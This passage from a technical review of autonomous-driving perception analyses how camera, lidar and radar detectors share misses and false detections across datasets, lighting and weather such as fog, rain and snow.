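The researchers trained a classifier to predict which of the four groups an object belonged to from its distance, direction, class, size, visibility and number of lidar points. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.81 for objects that neither detector found, the highest of the four groups, and 0.45 for those that only the camera detector found. Joint misses are thus fairly predictable from the geometry of the scene. For example, in one subset of distant pedestrians with few lidar points,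 both detectors missed 82%.

The most useful attribute changed with the object's distance. Within 10 m it was the number of lidar points, at 10–30 m the object's class, at 30–50 m its size, and beyond 50 m distance itself. The combined effect of distance and sparse points was larger than the effect of viewing direction, so a simple range limit for each sensor would describe these failures badly. The attributes did not include light or weather, because nuScenes records those per scene, not per object.

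These patterns also helped networks that combine camera and lidar data. The researchers made a map of each detector's expected recall from the training scenes and added it to four such networks. On the validation scenes, mAP rose by 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points. One of the networks, BEVFusion, gained 1.1 points with the map and 0.3 points with the same extra training but no map. A random map lowered its score by 0.2 points.

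### Objects behind the car

The camera detector's recall was lower than the lidar detector's by 7 percentage points in front of the car and 20 points behind it. The study suggests that the rear camera's wider-angle lens explains the larger gap behind the car. The rear camera has a focal length of 4 mm, compared with 5.5 mm for the front and side cameras, and all of them use the same image sensor (Fong, Liong et al., 2025, *nuScenes Revisited*). An object at a given distance therefore appears about a quarter smaller in the rear camera's image.

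This finding compares the two sensors' recall but doesn't measure how often both miss the same object. Lidar's recall minus the camera's equals the share of objects only lidar detects minus the share only the camera detects. The share that both miss doesn't appear in that difference, so it could be higher, lower, or the same behind the car.

### KITTI and Waymo

For the other two datasets, the study gives only the camera-only shares of two classes:

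| | nuScenes | KITTI | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found by camera only | 13.7% | 11.2% | 14.8% |
| Cars found by camera only | 5.3% | 3.8% | 5.1% |

These shares are similar across three sets of sensors, but a joint-miss ratio or ρ can't be calculated from them without the other three groups. The classifier provides some indirect evidence, because when it was trained on nuScenes and applied unchanged to KITTI and Waymo, it reached about 90% of the score of classifiers trained on those datasets. The front-to-rear difference can't be checked on KITTI, which has labels only for objects in front of the car.

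### Distant pedestrians and motionless ones

In *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*, Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters (2024) examined what makes pedestrians in the nuScenes validation set hard for camera and lidar detectors to find. They ran three camera detectors, which found 52% to 57% of the pedestrians, and three lidar detectors, which found 63% to 85%. They then compared each detector's misses with the pedestrian's distance, speed, posture, apparent size and occlusion, and with the place, time and weather.

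Kuznietsov and colleagues used three statistical methods, because no single method captures every kind of relationship. A rank correlation shows whether misses become more or less common as an attribute increases. Mutual information also captures relationships in which misses become more common and then less common. Both methods treat one attribute at a time, so the researchers also trained a model on all the attributes together and estimated how much each attribute contributed to its predictions.

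Camera misses were associated mainly with long distance, small apparent size and occlusion. Lidar misses depended less on distance and more on what the pedestrian was doing. The lidar detectors missed people who were standing, sitting or lying down more often than people who were moving. Kuznietsov and colleagues suggest that posture affects how many laser points a body returns. Another possible explanation is that moving people are farther from walls and parked cars, and the study doesn't establish causes. When all attributes were analysed together, PointPillars, the oldest type of lidar detector in the group, depended on a different mix of them from the other two.

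Occlusion made pedestrians harder for both camera and lidar to detect, so it is a likely common cause of misses. Distance and posture can affect the two sensors differently. A person standing still nearby is harder for lidar to detect than a moving one but fairly easy for a camera, while a person walking far away is harder for a camera than for lidar. By the reasoning of Littlewood and Miller's model, these opposite difficulties should reduce joint misses. However, Kuznietsov and colleagues analysed each detector separately and didn't count how often two of them missed the same person.

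Weather had little effect, but the recordings contain little bad weather. Rain never exceeded 3.4 mm an hour and visibility never fell below 6.3 km. The joint-miss ratio of 1.46 comes from the same validation set, so it wasn't measured in fog or heavy rain either.

### The same detector with two different scores

Both studies ran the lidar detector TransFusion-L on the nuScenes validation set. It found 49% of the pedestrians in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* and 85% in the study by Kuznietsov and colleagues. The first study reports that 37% of pedestrians were missed by both the camera and lidar detectors. If TransFusion-L had found 85% of pedestrians there too, it would have missed only 15%, so the joint figure could not have been higher than that.

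Part of the gap between the two studies comes from their confidence thresholds. Kuznietsov and colleagues chose the threshold for each detector that best balanced precision and recall, which was 0.14 for TransFusion-L. The other study used 0.3, which discards many correct but uncertain detections. The studies may also have scored somewhat different sets of pedestrians.

The matching rule is another likely cause. Kuznietsov and colleagues counted a detection as correct if its centre was within 2 m of the pedestrian's. The overlap rule is much stricter for thin objects. If a pedestrian's box is 0.7 m square from above, a detected box of the same size fails once it is more than 38 cm away, whereas a box for a car 4.6 m long can be 2.5 m too far forward or back and still pass. At 40 m, a one-pixel error in the pedestrian's image height is enough to put a camera detector's box more than 38 cm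 off, so the detector can recognise the person and still be scored as missing them. Caesar and colleagues chose to match by centre distance in the nuScenes benchmark partly for this reason.

Other scoring rules allow more error at long range. *Far3Det* (Gupta, Kanjani and colleagues, 2022), a study of detection beyond 50 m, proposes an error limit that grows with distance. The simplest version allows 0.8 m at 10 m and 4 m at 50 m. In Waymo's *3D Camera-Only Detection*, the separate rules for camera detectors correct any error along the line of sight that is below 10% of the object's distance, then check overlap.

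The effect of a strict rule on the measured dependence varies with which detections it rejects. Suppose it turns 30% of the camera's detections on nuScenes into misses, regardless of whether the lidar detector found the object. Joint misses then rise from 31.2% to 33.8%, but the joint-miss ratio falls from 1.46 to 1.26 and ρ from 0.40 to 0.30. The channels look more independent because the camera's added misses are unrelated to the lidar's. But depth errors grow with distance, and the lidar detector also misses distant objects more often, which pushes ρ back up. A confidence limit has a similar mixed effect if both detectors give their lowest confidence scores to the same distant objects.

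The study with the larger count also used overlap limits of 0.25 and 0.5 and confidence limits of 0.2 and 0.4. Most of the extracted patterns remained, with at least 71% agreement between the sets of rules. This is good evidence that the patterns are real, but it doesn't show how much the four shares changed.

### Weak detectors

A weak camera detector increases both the lidar-only share and joint misses, because it misses objects that a better one would have found. The researchers kept TransFusion-L and replaced StreamPETR with FCOS3D, an older camera detector with an mAP of 29.8%. The share of pedestrians that only the camera detector found fell from 13.7% to 6.4%. Since the lidar detector hadn't changed, every pedestrian lost from that group became a joint miss, so the joint-miss share must have risen from 37.1% to 44.4%.

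If a weak detector's additional misses are random, they lower ρ and the joint-miss ratio, as a strict matching rule does. The camera and lidar channels would then seem more independent in a car with a weaker camera detector, even though more people went undetected by both.

Results on joint misses go out of date as detectors improve. Better detectors will find many of the objects that today's versions miss through poor training, and those they still miss may be the ones that no sensor on the car can observe well. Joint misses would then become rarer, but the remaining errors could be more strongly correlated.

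### Objects that the scoring leaves out

A count of misses can include only labelled objects, and lidar strongly influences which objects get labelled. Fong and colleagues, who helped build nuScenes, repeat its rule that every box must contain a lidar or radar point, but the published files don't always follow it. Gupta and colleagues counted 187,528 labelled boxes in the validation set and found no lidar point in 29,275 of them, or 15.6%. Annotators had filled in some of these boxes from earlier or later frames and drawn others with the help of camera images.

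Evaluations usually exclude such boxes before scoring. Gupta and colleagues report that the nuScenes evaluation filters them out by default. MMDetection3D, a widely used software toolbox, generally treats a box as valid only if it contains at least one lidar or radar point. The rules in Waymo's *3D Detection* exclude labelled boxes without lidar points from its main benchmark. The count of 187,544 objects probably includes such boxes, because it nearly matches Gupta and colleagues' unfiltered total.

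Keeping the boxes without lidar points affects the result, because about two-thirds of them belong to objects hidden behind something else, which a camera is also likely to miss. Suppose the lidar detector missed all of these boxes and the camera detector missed nine in ten. Dropping them would then have removed 45% of the joint misses without improving either detector. Together, the detectors would have missed 20.3% of the remaining objects instead of 31.2% of all objects, and ρ would have been 0.31 instead of 0.40. The joint-miss ratio would have changed little, from 1.46 to 1.51.

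The other third, 5.4% of all labelled boxes, are unobstructed objects that returned no laser light, mostly because they were too far away. A camera may still detect these. When the scoring drops an object that only the camera detector found, it removes a case where the camera helped, so the measured dependence rises. The overall effect of filtering depends on whether hidden or unobstructed objects are more common, and on nuScenes hidden objects are more common.

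Some objects never receive a label. Gupta and colleagues checked 20 frames from each of the 150 validation scenes for missing labels beyond 50 m. They rejected a scene if any of those frames lacked more than two labels, which left 38 scenes. If only the camera detector reports an unlabelled car, the scoring records a ghost for the camera and no miss for the lidar. If both detectors miss the car, the scoring records nothing. Both detectors missed 58% of the labelled objects beyond 50 m, while the camera detector alone found 4%, so missing labels at that range probably hide far more joint misses than camera-only detections, which would make the two detectors' errors look less dependent than they are.

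Labels based on lidar can also overstate how often cameras miss objects. Fong and colleagues point out that nuScenes contains objects that lidar or radar detected but no camera could see. Each of these counts as a camera miss, and if the lidar detector finds the object, the miss adds to the lidar-only share and lowers ρ. To prevent this, Waymo's camera benchmark ignores objects with no points from the roof lidar, which sits next to the cameras and has almost the same view.

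### Ghosts

The count by detector covers only misses. Finding out whether camera and lidar ghosts coincide would require comparing the two detectors' false reports place by place. *VaLID* (Vats, Nizam and Davis, 2024) comes close to this comparison with a method for removing lidar ghosts. For each car the lidar detector reports, the method checks for a camera detection that overlaps it in the image. A small neural network takes both boxes and their confidence scores, with zeros in place of the camera values if there is no match, and keeps or rejects the lidar report.

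Vats and colleagues tested the method on KITTI with two lidar detectors and three camera detectors. On the hardest setting, the lidar detector PV-RCNN correctly reported 5,364 cars and produced 3,620 ghosts, or false detections. Checking these reports against YOLO-NAS, a general-purpose camera detector, left 965 ghosts and 5,278 correct reports, a reduction of 73% and 1.6% respectively. The same check removed 44% of the ghosts from the other lidar detector, TED-S. Across all their tests, they report an average reduction in ghosts of 63.9%.

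This suggests that a camera detector doesn't repeat most lidar ghosts, but the 27% of PV-RCNN's ghosts that survived the YOLO-NAS check is only a rough guide to how many the two detectors share. The network also uses the lidar detector's confidence, so it could reject some ghosts based on that alone. It may keep others that no camera box supports, because its training penalised losing a real car ten times as heavily as accepting a ghost.

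Even a much smaller share could indicate strong dependence, because independent detectors would rarely produce ghosts in the same part of an image at the same moment. If only a few per cent of lidar ghosts had a camera ghost in the same place, the overlap would be well above chance. Some of the apparent overlap would come from missing labels, however. If both detectors report a real car that the annotators overlooked, the two reports count as matching ghosts. Missing labels can therefore make ghosts look more dependent than they are, and misses more independent.

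Kuznietsov and colleagues found that camera detectors produced more ghost pedestrians at long range, while distance mattered less for lidar detectors. Some of the distant camera ghosts were probably real people whom the camera had placed more than 2 m from their true position.

### Adding radar

The camera and lidar results aren't enough to calculate how often camera, lidar and radar all miss the same object, even if we also knew how often radar shares misses with each of the other two. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* leaves radar to future work.

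The nuScenes cars recorded radar in the same scenes, so someone could run a radar detector on them and sort the same boxes into eight groups instead of four. A weak radar detector would make the result hard to interpret. If it missed 90% of objects, its joint-miss ratio with any other channel could never exceed 1.11, even if it detected nothing that the other channel had missed. K-Radar has denser 4D radar and might be a better choice, but its annotators drew most boxes in the lidar data, so the count would often omit objects that radar can detect and lidar can't.

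## Darkness, low sun and glare

Darkness should make only cameras miss more objects, because lidar and radar send out their own signals. In published results, lidar detectors also score much worse on the night scenes of nuScenes, but most of that drop probably has other causes.

### How light affects each sensor

A camera pixel counts photons, and the count varies randomly even when nothing in the scene changes. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the typical variation is √N. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons therefore varies by 1%, and one that collects 100 varies by 10%. A dark coat may differ from the road behind it by less than 10%, in which case the 10% variation hides the person's outline.

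A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs the image. If a car turns at 20° per second, a 1/50-second exposure smears the image from the nuScenes front camera by about 8 pixels, more than half the width of a pedestrian 40 m away (about 14 pixels).

Too much light also hides objects. Once a pixel reaches its maximum value, more light doesn't change it. Low sun or oncoming headlights saturate the pixels around them, and light scattered inside the lens reduces contrast elsewhere in the image. Possenti and colleagues also list sudden changes in illumination, such as at the end of a tunnel.

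A lidar's receiver collects sunlight at the laser's wavelength along with the laser's reflections. The electronics can subtract the average level of this background light but not its random variation, which grows with the square root of the amount of light. To avoid false detections from this variation, a lidar has to discard weak signals, including real ones from distant or dark objects. Lidar should therefore work slightly better at night, if darkness affects it at all.

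Low sun can impair the camera and lidar at the same time. It saturates the camera's pixels and adds noise to the lidar's receiver in the same direction, so it could cause both to miss objects there.

Sunlight contains almost no energy at radar's 4 mm wavelength, and Possenti and colleagues describe radar as largely immune to poor illumination. None of the day and night comparisons below includes a radar-only detector, so the case for radar is based on physics rather than detection scores.

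### The same vehicles by day and night

Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MR-LiDAR*, measured how much daylight changes what a lidar records. They set up four lidars, with 16 to 128 beams, one after another beside a straight campus road. A car and an SUV drove past each lidar at 10 km/h, in sunshine (28,256 lux) and at night (81 lux). They then paired day and night frames in which the vehicle's position matched to within 15 cm, and compared the number of laser points on it.

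The lidars returned almost the same number of points by day and at night, although visible light was about 350 times brighter by day. For each combination of lidar and vehicle, the median ratio of daytime to night-time points was between 0.98 and 1.04. If infrared light fell by the same factor at night, the random variation it caused in the receiver was about 19 times smaller.

This is good evidence that ordinary daylight has little effect on how well lidar records a nearby vehicle. It is weaker evidence about faint objects, because Cui and colleagues kept only frames with at least 40 points on the vehicle. That rule removes many of the frames that depend on the weakest returns, which sunlight should affect first. The ratios also combine positions all along the road, so they can't be used to isolate returns from the direction of a low sun.

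### Why lidar scores fall at night on nuScenes

*BEVFusion* (2022), the study that introduced the fusion network of that name, also scored a lidar detector and a camera detector separately by day and night:

| Detector | Day mAP | Night mAP | Share of day score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (lidar) | 62.8% | 35.4% | 56% |
| BEVDet/LSS (camera) | 33.7% | 13.5% | 40% |

The lidar detector's 44% drop in score is more likely due to the mix of objects than to darkness. If darkness were the cause, the measurements by Cui and colleagues would be very hard to explain. Sural, Sahu and Rajkumar (2024) report in *ContextualFusion* that the night part of the nuScenes validation set has no buses, trailers, construction vehicles or traffic cones, which leaves six of the ten classes.

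The effect on mAP depends on how the scoring treats the four absent classes. Under Caesar and colleagues' rules, a class scores zero if the detector never reaches 10% recall and 10% precision on it, and no detector can reach 10% recall on a class with no objects. If *BEVFusion* scored the four absent classes as zero and averaged over all ten, even a perfect detector would have scored 60% at night. The lidar detector's average over the six remaining classes would then be 35.4 × 10 ÷ 6, or 59.0%, and the camera detector's would be 22.5%.

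On that assumption, the lidar detector's drop shrinks from 27.4 percentage points to 3.8. The true drop could be larger or smaller, because the daytime score of 62.8% still covers all ten classes, and the six that remain at night may be easier or harder to detect than the other four.

The comparison between camera and lidar is more reliable, because zeros for absent classes lower both scores by the same proportion. At night, the camera detector kept 40% of its daytime score and the lidar detector kept 56%. The camera detector's night score was therefore 29% lower than if it had also kept 56%. In their own tests, Caesar and colleagues found that a lidar detector lost 36% of its score at night and two camera detectors lost 55% and 58%. By the same calculation, the camera detectors' night scores were 30% and 34% lower than if they had also lost 36%.

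Some of this further loss may still come from the class mix, because data without traffic cones leaves out a class that camera detectors may detect better than lidar detectors do. In 2019, the leading camera detector on nuScenes had an AP of 48.7% for traffic cones, compared with 30.8% for the lidar detector PointPillars.

The streets matter too, because the day and night frames come from different drives. *BEVFusion* also tests networks on mapping walkways, crossings and lane dividers. The lidar network's score on this task fell from 48.9% by day to 37.0% at night. Different road layouts might explain this drop, whereas a shortage of buses can't.

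The night sample is also small. *Selection, Not Fusion* (2026), a study of depth estimation from radar and camera, counts 587 night frames and 5,282 day frames in the validation set. At about 39 frames per scene, the night frames make up 15 scenes, or five minutes of driving. Whether the study's network outranked a competitor at night depended on the random seed used in training.

Caesar and colleagues add that the night scenes contain very few objects and that poor visibility makes them harder to label. A correct detection of an unlabeled object counts as a false detection, so missing labels can lower a lidar detector's score even if it misses nothing.

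### One motorway by day and night

For *WorkIng*, Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026) drove through the same motorway construction site by day and at night, about a week apart, to avoid comparing different streets. They trained separate networks on the day and night recordings. Lidar detection reached an mAP of 76% by day and 78% at night, while camera detection reached 37% by day and 33% at night.

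These averages also cover different classes, because the night recording contained too few buses, motorcycles and pedestrians for Xie and colleagues to score. Some of these were among the hardest objects to detect by day, when the lidar detector had an AP of only 37% for buses. Leaving them out made the night scores look better, whereas absent classes on nuScenes probably made night scores look worse than they were.

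The table compares only the classes scored both by day and at night. The last row gives averages calculated from the study's results.

| AP | Lidar, day | Lidar, night | Camera, day | Camera, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and vans | 95% | 88% | 60% | 43% |
| Trucks | 89% | 87% | 47% | 57% |
| Trailers | 87% | 44% | 39% | 1% |
| Barriers | 86% | 92% | 39% | 30% |
| Average | 89% | 78% | 46% | 33% |

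With the classes matched, the lidar detector got worse at night, but almost entirely because of trailers. Without trailers, the lidar detector averages 90% by day and 89% at night, and the camera detector averages 49% by day and 43% at night. Darkness probably explains much of the camera detector's loss on cars and barriers. It doesn't explain its improvement on trucks, which may be chance, since the night recording contains only 55 trucks.

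The results for trailers suggest that camera and lidar detection can fail for the same reason, a shortage of training examples. The lidar recorded trailers equally well by day and at night, with an average of 1,984 and 1,979 laser points per trailer. But the night recording contained only 48 trailers, compared with 511 in the day recording, so both night networks may not have learned to recognise trailers well. The test is also small. Xie and colleagues set aside a tenth of the night recording for it, which would contain about five trailers if they were evenly spread.

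Xie and colleagues added training data from a general driving dataset and simulated construction sites, and both detectors improved more at night than by day, which supports this explanation. The lidar detector's mAP rose from 76% to 79% by day and from 78% to 86% at night. The camera detector's rose from 37% to 41% by day and from 33% to 44% at night. Scarce night data can therefore weaken a lidar detector even when the lidar itself works normally.

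### Simulated darkness and glare

Researchers can also keep traffic and streets the same by altering daytime images. *UniDA3D* (2026) creates night versions of all 6,019 frames in the nuScenes validation set. The objects in each frame stay the same, so a drop in a camera detector's performance can't come from a change in the mix of object classes.

*MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that adds simulated faults to recorded data. It simulates darkness by adding the kind of random noise that a low photon count produces, and overexposure by raising the brightness of every pixel by 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the strongest setting, all pixels that were brighter than 0.3 reach the maximum, which erases the differences in brightness between them.

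In tests, five networks that combine camera and lidar data kept 93% to 99% of their usual nuScenes detection score in simulated darkness and 94% to 99% with overexposure, averaged over three levels of severity. Half of this score is mAP and half is the accuracy of the boxes. Because the lidar data stayed intact, these small losses don't show how a camera-only detector would perform.

Both kinds of corruption are also milder than a real night in some ways. Brightening the whole image evenly doesn't reproduce a low sun that washes out one part of it, and noise alone doesn't reproduce motion blur or headlights. Sural and colleagues generated night scenes in a driving simulator, which adds glare from street lights, tail lights and wet roads. Half of their more than 4,000 simulated frames are night scenes, a much larger share than in nuScenes.

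A benchmark that darkens only the camera images can't test whether camera and lidar errors are independent at night. The lidar data is unchanged, so a lidar-only detector makes the same errors as before. The benchmark misses any effect of real nights on lidar detectors, such as errors caused by unfamiliar traffic or scarce training data.

### What night does to joint misses

Suppose a lidar detector misses 5% of objects both by day and at night, while a camera detector misses 10% by day and 30% at night. If their errors are independent within each period, both miss 0.5% of objects by day and 1.5% at night, but the joint-miss ratio stays at 1. By the law of total covariance, lighting adds no dependence between the errors as long as one detector's miss rate stays constant, however badly the other performs. The car is still less safe at night, because the camera detects fewer of the objects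 that the lidar misses.

Now suppose scarce night data raises the lidar detector's miss rate to 8% at night. The two detectors then miss the same 2.4% of objects at night. If half of all frames are at night, the overall joint-miss ratio rises to 1.1. A low sun that impaired both sensors would have a similar effect, concentrated in one direction and a few minutes of the day.

The measurements from the roadside lidars and the motorway are closer to the case where lidar's miss rate stays nearly constant as lighting changes, at least for common vehicles. Lighting that makes the camera miss more objects therefore has fairly little effect on lidar, but their errors don't offset each other as they would if lidar clearly improved at night.

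There is much less evidence about pedestrians. The night recording by Xie and colleagues includes two people, and Cui and colleagues recorded no pedestrians. People may cross in less expected places at night, which could make them harder for every detector to recognise, but neither dataset is enough to test this. The joint-miss count on nuScenes included pedestrians, and repeating it on just the 15 night scenes would give a first estimate, though from very few people.

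## Fog, rain, snow and spray

Darkness mostly affects the camera, but fog affects both the camera and the lidar because its droplets scatter visible light and laser light about equally. Radar signals pass through fog with little loss. Rain and wet snow can weaken all three sensors, as can water, dirt and ice on the sensors themselves.

### Droplet size and wavelength

A droplet's effect on a wave depends on its size relative to the wavelength. Droplets much smaller than the wavelength hardly disturb the wave, while much larger ones scatter it strongly, and for these the exact wavelength makes little difference.

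Fog droplets are often about 10 micrometres across, 11 times the wavelength of a 905-nanometre lidar and 18 times that of green light. Fog therefore weakens laser light and visible light by similar amounts. The same droplet is only about 1/400 as wide as the 4 mm wavelength of an automotive radar.

Raindrops are often a millimetre or more across, which is large enough to scatter radar waves. Paek and colleagues describe these waves as able to pass through raindrops and snowflakes, which is a fair approximation over the short distances that matter in traffic. Standard models put the loss at roughly 10 decibels per kilometre in heavy rain of 25 mm an hour. For a car 100 m away, the signal travels 200 m and loses 2 decibels, or 37% of its power. A radar echo also weakens with the fourth power of distance, so a radar that can just detect the car at 100 m in dry air can still detect it at about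 90 m in this rain. The raindrops also return echoes, which can hide a weak echo from a pedestrian.

### How fog weakens light

A lidar's light crosses the fog twice, on the way to an object and on the way back:

power received in fog = power received in clear air × e^(−2αR)

R is the distance to the object, and α, the extinction coefficient, describes how much light the fog removes per metre. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which the contrast of a dark object falls to 5%. This distance is about 3 ÷ α.

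When visibility is 100 m, the extinction coefficient α is 0.03 per metre, so a pedestrian 40 m away returns e^(−2.4), or 9%, of the laser power they would return in clear air. When visibility is 50 m, they return 0.8%. The returned power also falls with the square of distance, as it does in clear air. A lidar that can just detect an object at 200 m in clear air can detect it only up to about 48 m when visibility is 100 m.

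The camera relies on light that crosses the fog once. The pedestrian's contrast with the background falls to e^(−αR) of its clear-air value, which is 30% when visibility is 100 m and 9% when it is 50 m. The lidar formula also depends on α and R, so thicker fog and greater distance weaken both sensors. They should therefore tend to miss the same distant pedestrians.

A detector can still find an object when the return is weaker. *L4DR* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) added simulated fog to lidar recordings from View-of-Delft, a Dutch dataset, and tested the lidar detector PointPillars on the same scenes at each fog level. The visibilities in the table are calculated from the paper's values of α.

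| Visibility | AP, cars | AP, pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| No fog | 73.5% | 58.4% |
| 100 m | 72.7% | 55.6% |
| 50 m | 51.4% | 47.2% |
| 30 m | 31.9% | 37.7% |
| 15 m | 8.8% | 12.9% |

The scores barely changed at a visibility of 100 m, probably because most nearby objects return far more light than the detector needs. The scores fell steeply in thicker fog.

### Reflections from snow and spray

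Droplets and snowflakes can cause false detections as well as misses, because they scatter some of the laser light straight back to the lidar. In *DSOR*, a study of how to filter snow out of lidar data, Kurup and Bos (2021) explain that a lidar can record falling snow as diffuse solid objects, even though the flakes are often smaller than the beam's cross-section. They cite a study in which the chance of detecting snow followed a log-normal curve, rising quickly with distance to a peak and then falling slowly. Images from *RADIATE* (2020), a radar dataset that covers bad weather, show false lidar points of this kind.

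The same droplets can cause a false detection and hide a real object. Some lidars report only the strongest return from each pulse. If dense spray reflects more light than a pedestrian behind it, the lidar reports the spray and misses the pedestrian. Spray is especially easy to mistake for a vehicle because tyres throw it up in a compact cloud behind a moving vehicle, where another could plausibly be.

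Heavy snow can also prevent a lidar from detecting enough of the scene. In *Radar SLAM* (2021), a lidar-based method for tracking a vehicle's position lost track of it as the snow grew heavier, because the lidar was recording reflections from snowflakes and very little of the surrounding structures. The radar-based method kept working.

A camera detector probably wouldn't mistake the same patch of snow or spray for a car, because the patch has no car-like outline in the image. Radar ghosts often have a different cause, such as echoes that bounce off several surfaces. These differences suggest that ghosts from weather coincide across sensors less often than misses do, but the weather studies below report average precision and don't count ghosts that appear in more than one sensor.

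### Water, dirt and ice on the sensors

Fog impairs the detection of distant objects most because the light crosses more of it. A layer of mud or ice on the sensor weakens the signal from near and far objects, and it can remain after the weather clears. Possenti and colleagues list condensation and raindrops on the camera lens, dirt and ice on the lidar's window, and contamination on the radome, the cover in front of a radar's antennas.

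After five minutes of driving in heavy snow, the K-Radar car had snow over its front camera lens and the surfaces of its lidar and radar, as a photograph by Paek and colleagues shows. In sleet, frost formed on the front of the lidar, and its laser could no longer reach some objects ahead. In rain, the drops slid off, so the lidar still recorded at least some points from such objects. Much of the lidar's trouble in sleet and heavy snow therefore came from the covering on its surface, and Paek and colleagues suggest fitting a wiper.

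The camera had similar problems. *DinoRADE* (2026), a study of radar and camera detection, estimates that weather blocked the front camera's view partly in 7,500 of K-Radar's 35,000 frames, heavily in 4,800 and fully in 4,900. About 21,400 of the dataset's frames show fog, rain, sleet or snow, so the camera's view was obstructed in roughly four out of five of them.

The radar kept working under its layer of snow, but a wet cover is a greater problem. Liquid water strongly absorbs waves of this length, whereas ice and dry snow absorb little. A film of water a tenth of a millimetre thick absorbs roughly half the signal on the way out and half of the remainder on the way back, leaving about a quarter of the power, compared with 63% after 200 m of heavy rain in the earlier example. A radar that works well under dry snow can therefore weaken when the snow starts to melt on its cover.

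Engineers can do more about a dirty sensor than about fog. A camera behind a wiped windscreen and a lidar with its own heater are less likely to be blocked at the same time than two unprotected sensors on the front of the car.

### K-Radar results by weather

Bijelic and colleagues recorded the *Seeing Through Fog* dataset when most driving datasets contained little or no fog. They trained their fusion network only on clear-weather data and designed it to give less weight to any sensor whose data carried little information, such as a camera in thick fog. Kurup and Bos object that the dataset's weather isn't severe. Many later studies compare sensors on K-Radar instead.

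The table shows average precision for cars on K-Radar. *RADE-Net* (Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues, 2026) reports the scores for the lidar detector Voxel-RCNN and for the paper's own radar detector, also called RADE-Net. Paek and colleagues published the original scores for PointPillars and for their radar detector, RTNH. The rows marked "later test" and "newer labels" come from *L4DR*, which also includes a version of RTNH that uses lidar data. Labels and matching rules vary between rows, so scores are best compared within a row.

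| Sensor | Detector | Normal | Fog | Rain | Sleet | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | Voxel-RCNN | 81.8% | 48.8% | 47.1% | 46.9% | 37.2% |
| Lidar | PointPillars, original | 52.3% | 42.2% | 44.5% | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| Lidar | RTNH, later test | 73.1% | 84.8% | 64.5% | 53.4% | 52.9% |
| Lidar | PointPillars, newer labels | 68.1% | 89.2% | 77.7% | 59.1% | 51.5% |
| Radar | RTNH, original | 49.9% | 52.8% | 42.0% | 41.5% | 44.5% |
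| Radar | RTNH, later test | 37.6% | 41.2% | 29.2% | 49.1% | 43.1% |
| Radar | RTNH, newer labels | 35.5% | 79.3% | 40.3% | 48.1% | 52.6% |
| Radar | RADE-Net | 60.7% | 85.4% | 55.4% | 63.6% | 67.6% |

In fog, the lidar detector Voxel-RCNN lost two-fifths of its score, while the original RTNH, which uses radar, improved slightly. Two other lidar results rose, one of them by 21 percentage points. Fog can't have improved the lidar's data, so something else must have raised those scores, and the first two results alone don't show that fog disables lidar and spares radar.

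The likely explanation is that the fog scenes were easier. Paek and colleagues recorded all their normal-weather scenes in and around Daejeon, and all their fog, rain, sleet and snow scenes in Gangwon province. There are six fog sequences of about a minute each, four on mountain roads and two in roadside parking spaces. None of the normal-weather sequences shows either kind of place. The two columns therefore differ in road and traffic as well as weather.

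The distance of the labelled cars may also affect the scores. *L4DR* reports that 40% of labelled objects are within 25 m in severe weather, compared with 37% in normal weather, and 23% are beyond 50 m, compared with 27%. These differences seem too small to explain why radar RTNH scored 35.5% in normal weather and 79.3% in fog on the newer labels. But the distance figures combine all kinds of severe weather, and the fog scenes may differ more from normal weather.

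*L4DR* suggests using the radar scores to judge how hard the scenes are, on the assumption that weather has little effect on radar. On the newer labels, the lidar detector's lead over radar shrinks from 33 percentage points in normal weather to 10 in fog, which would mean that fog harms lidar. But in the later test with the older labels, the lead grows from 36 points to 44. The assumption about radar also means the method can't show whether radar and lidar share a weakness.

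The results are clearer for sleet and heavy snow, where all four lidar detectors in the table scored lower than in normal weather, while radar showed no consistent drop. Another result in *L4DR* is only partly consistent with this. In heavy snow, PointPillars improved from 46.7% to 55.2% under a loose matching rule but fell from 21.8% to 12.9% under a stricter one. Most of the evidence, including the frost and snow on the lidar's surface, suggests that these conditions harm an unprotected lidar much more than a radar.

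Rain is the only weather in the table in which most detectors of both types scored lower, three of the four for lidar and three of the four for radar. A common cause could explain this, but the roads differed here too. In the original test, radar's drop in rain also nearly disappears when the scoring compares boxes only from above, with 58.5% in normal weather and 58.4% in rain.

### Labels when the lidar sees too little

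The K-Radar annotators usually drew a car's box in the lidar data. When weather had removed the car's lidar points, they used a map of radar echoes and a dashboard camera image instead, and set the car's height to a preset value for its type.

This method kept some of the lidar's worst failures in the data, but it favours radar, because a car that returned no laser light was more likely to be labelled if it produced a clear radar echo. *RADIATE*'s annotators drew their boxes on radar images after checking the camera, which creates a similar bias.

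Some later versions of the K-Radar labels filled some gaps automatically, using lidar and camera data, and others marked which objects were physically visible to the radar and lidar. *DinoRADE* still found correct detections that were counted as ghosts because the object had no label. As on nuScenes, missing labels can also hide joint misses.

### Adding lidar or a camera in bad weather

Lidar weakened by bad weather can still supply useful information that camera and radar do not. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, added lidar data to two camera-radar networks and tested them on K-Radar. With boxes compared from above, the AP of one network, CRN, rose from 41.5% to 66.4% over all weather. CRN gained 31 percentage points in normal weather, 12 in sleet and 9 in heavy snow, as one would expect if snow had weakened the lidar. The other network, RobuRCDet, gained about 15 points in each of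 these conditions.

Adding a camera helped less reliably. Park and colleagues added a camera to two networks that combined lidar and radar, then retrained them. In sleet, the average precision of 3D-LRF fell from 37.7% to 18.4%. In heavy snow, the other network's score for full three-dimensional boxes fell from 37.0% to 32.2%, although its overall score rose slightly. Both networks improved when the image was clear, so the declines probably came from images in which the camera's view was blocked.

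Park and colleagues then trained the networks to estimate how reliable each part of the image was and to suppress the unreliable parts. This removed most of the losses. When snow, rain or fog covered the whole image, the result was about the same as with no camera.

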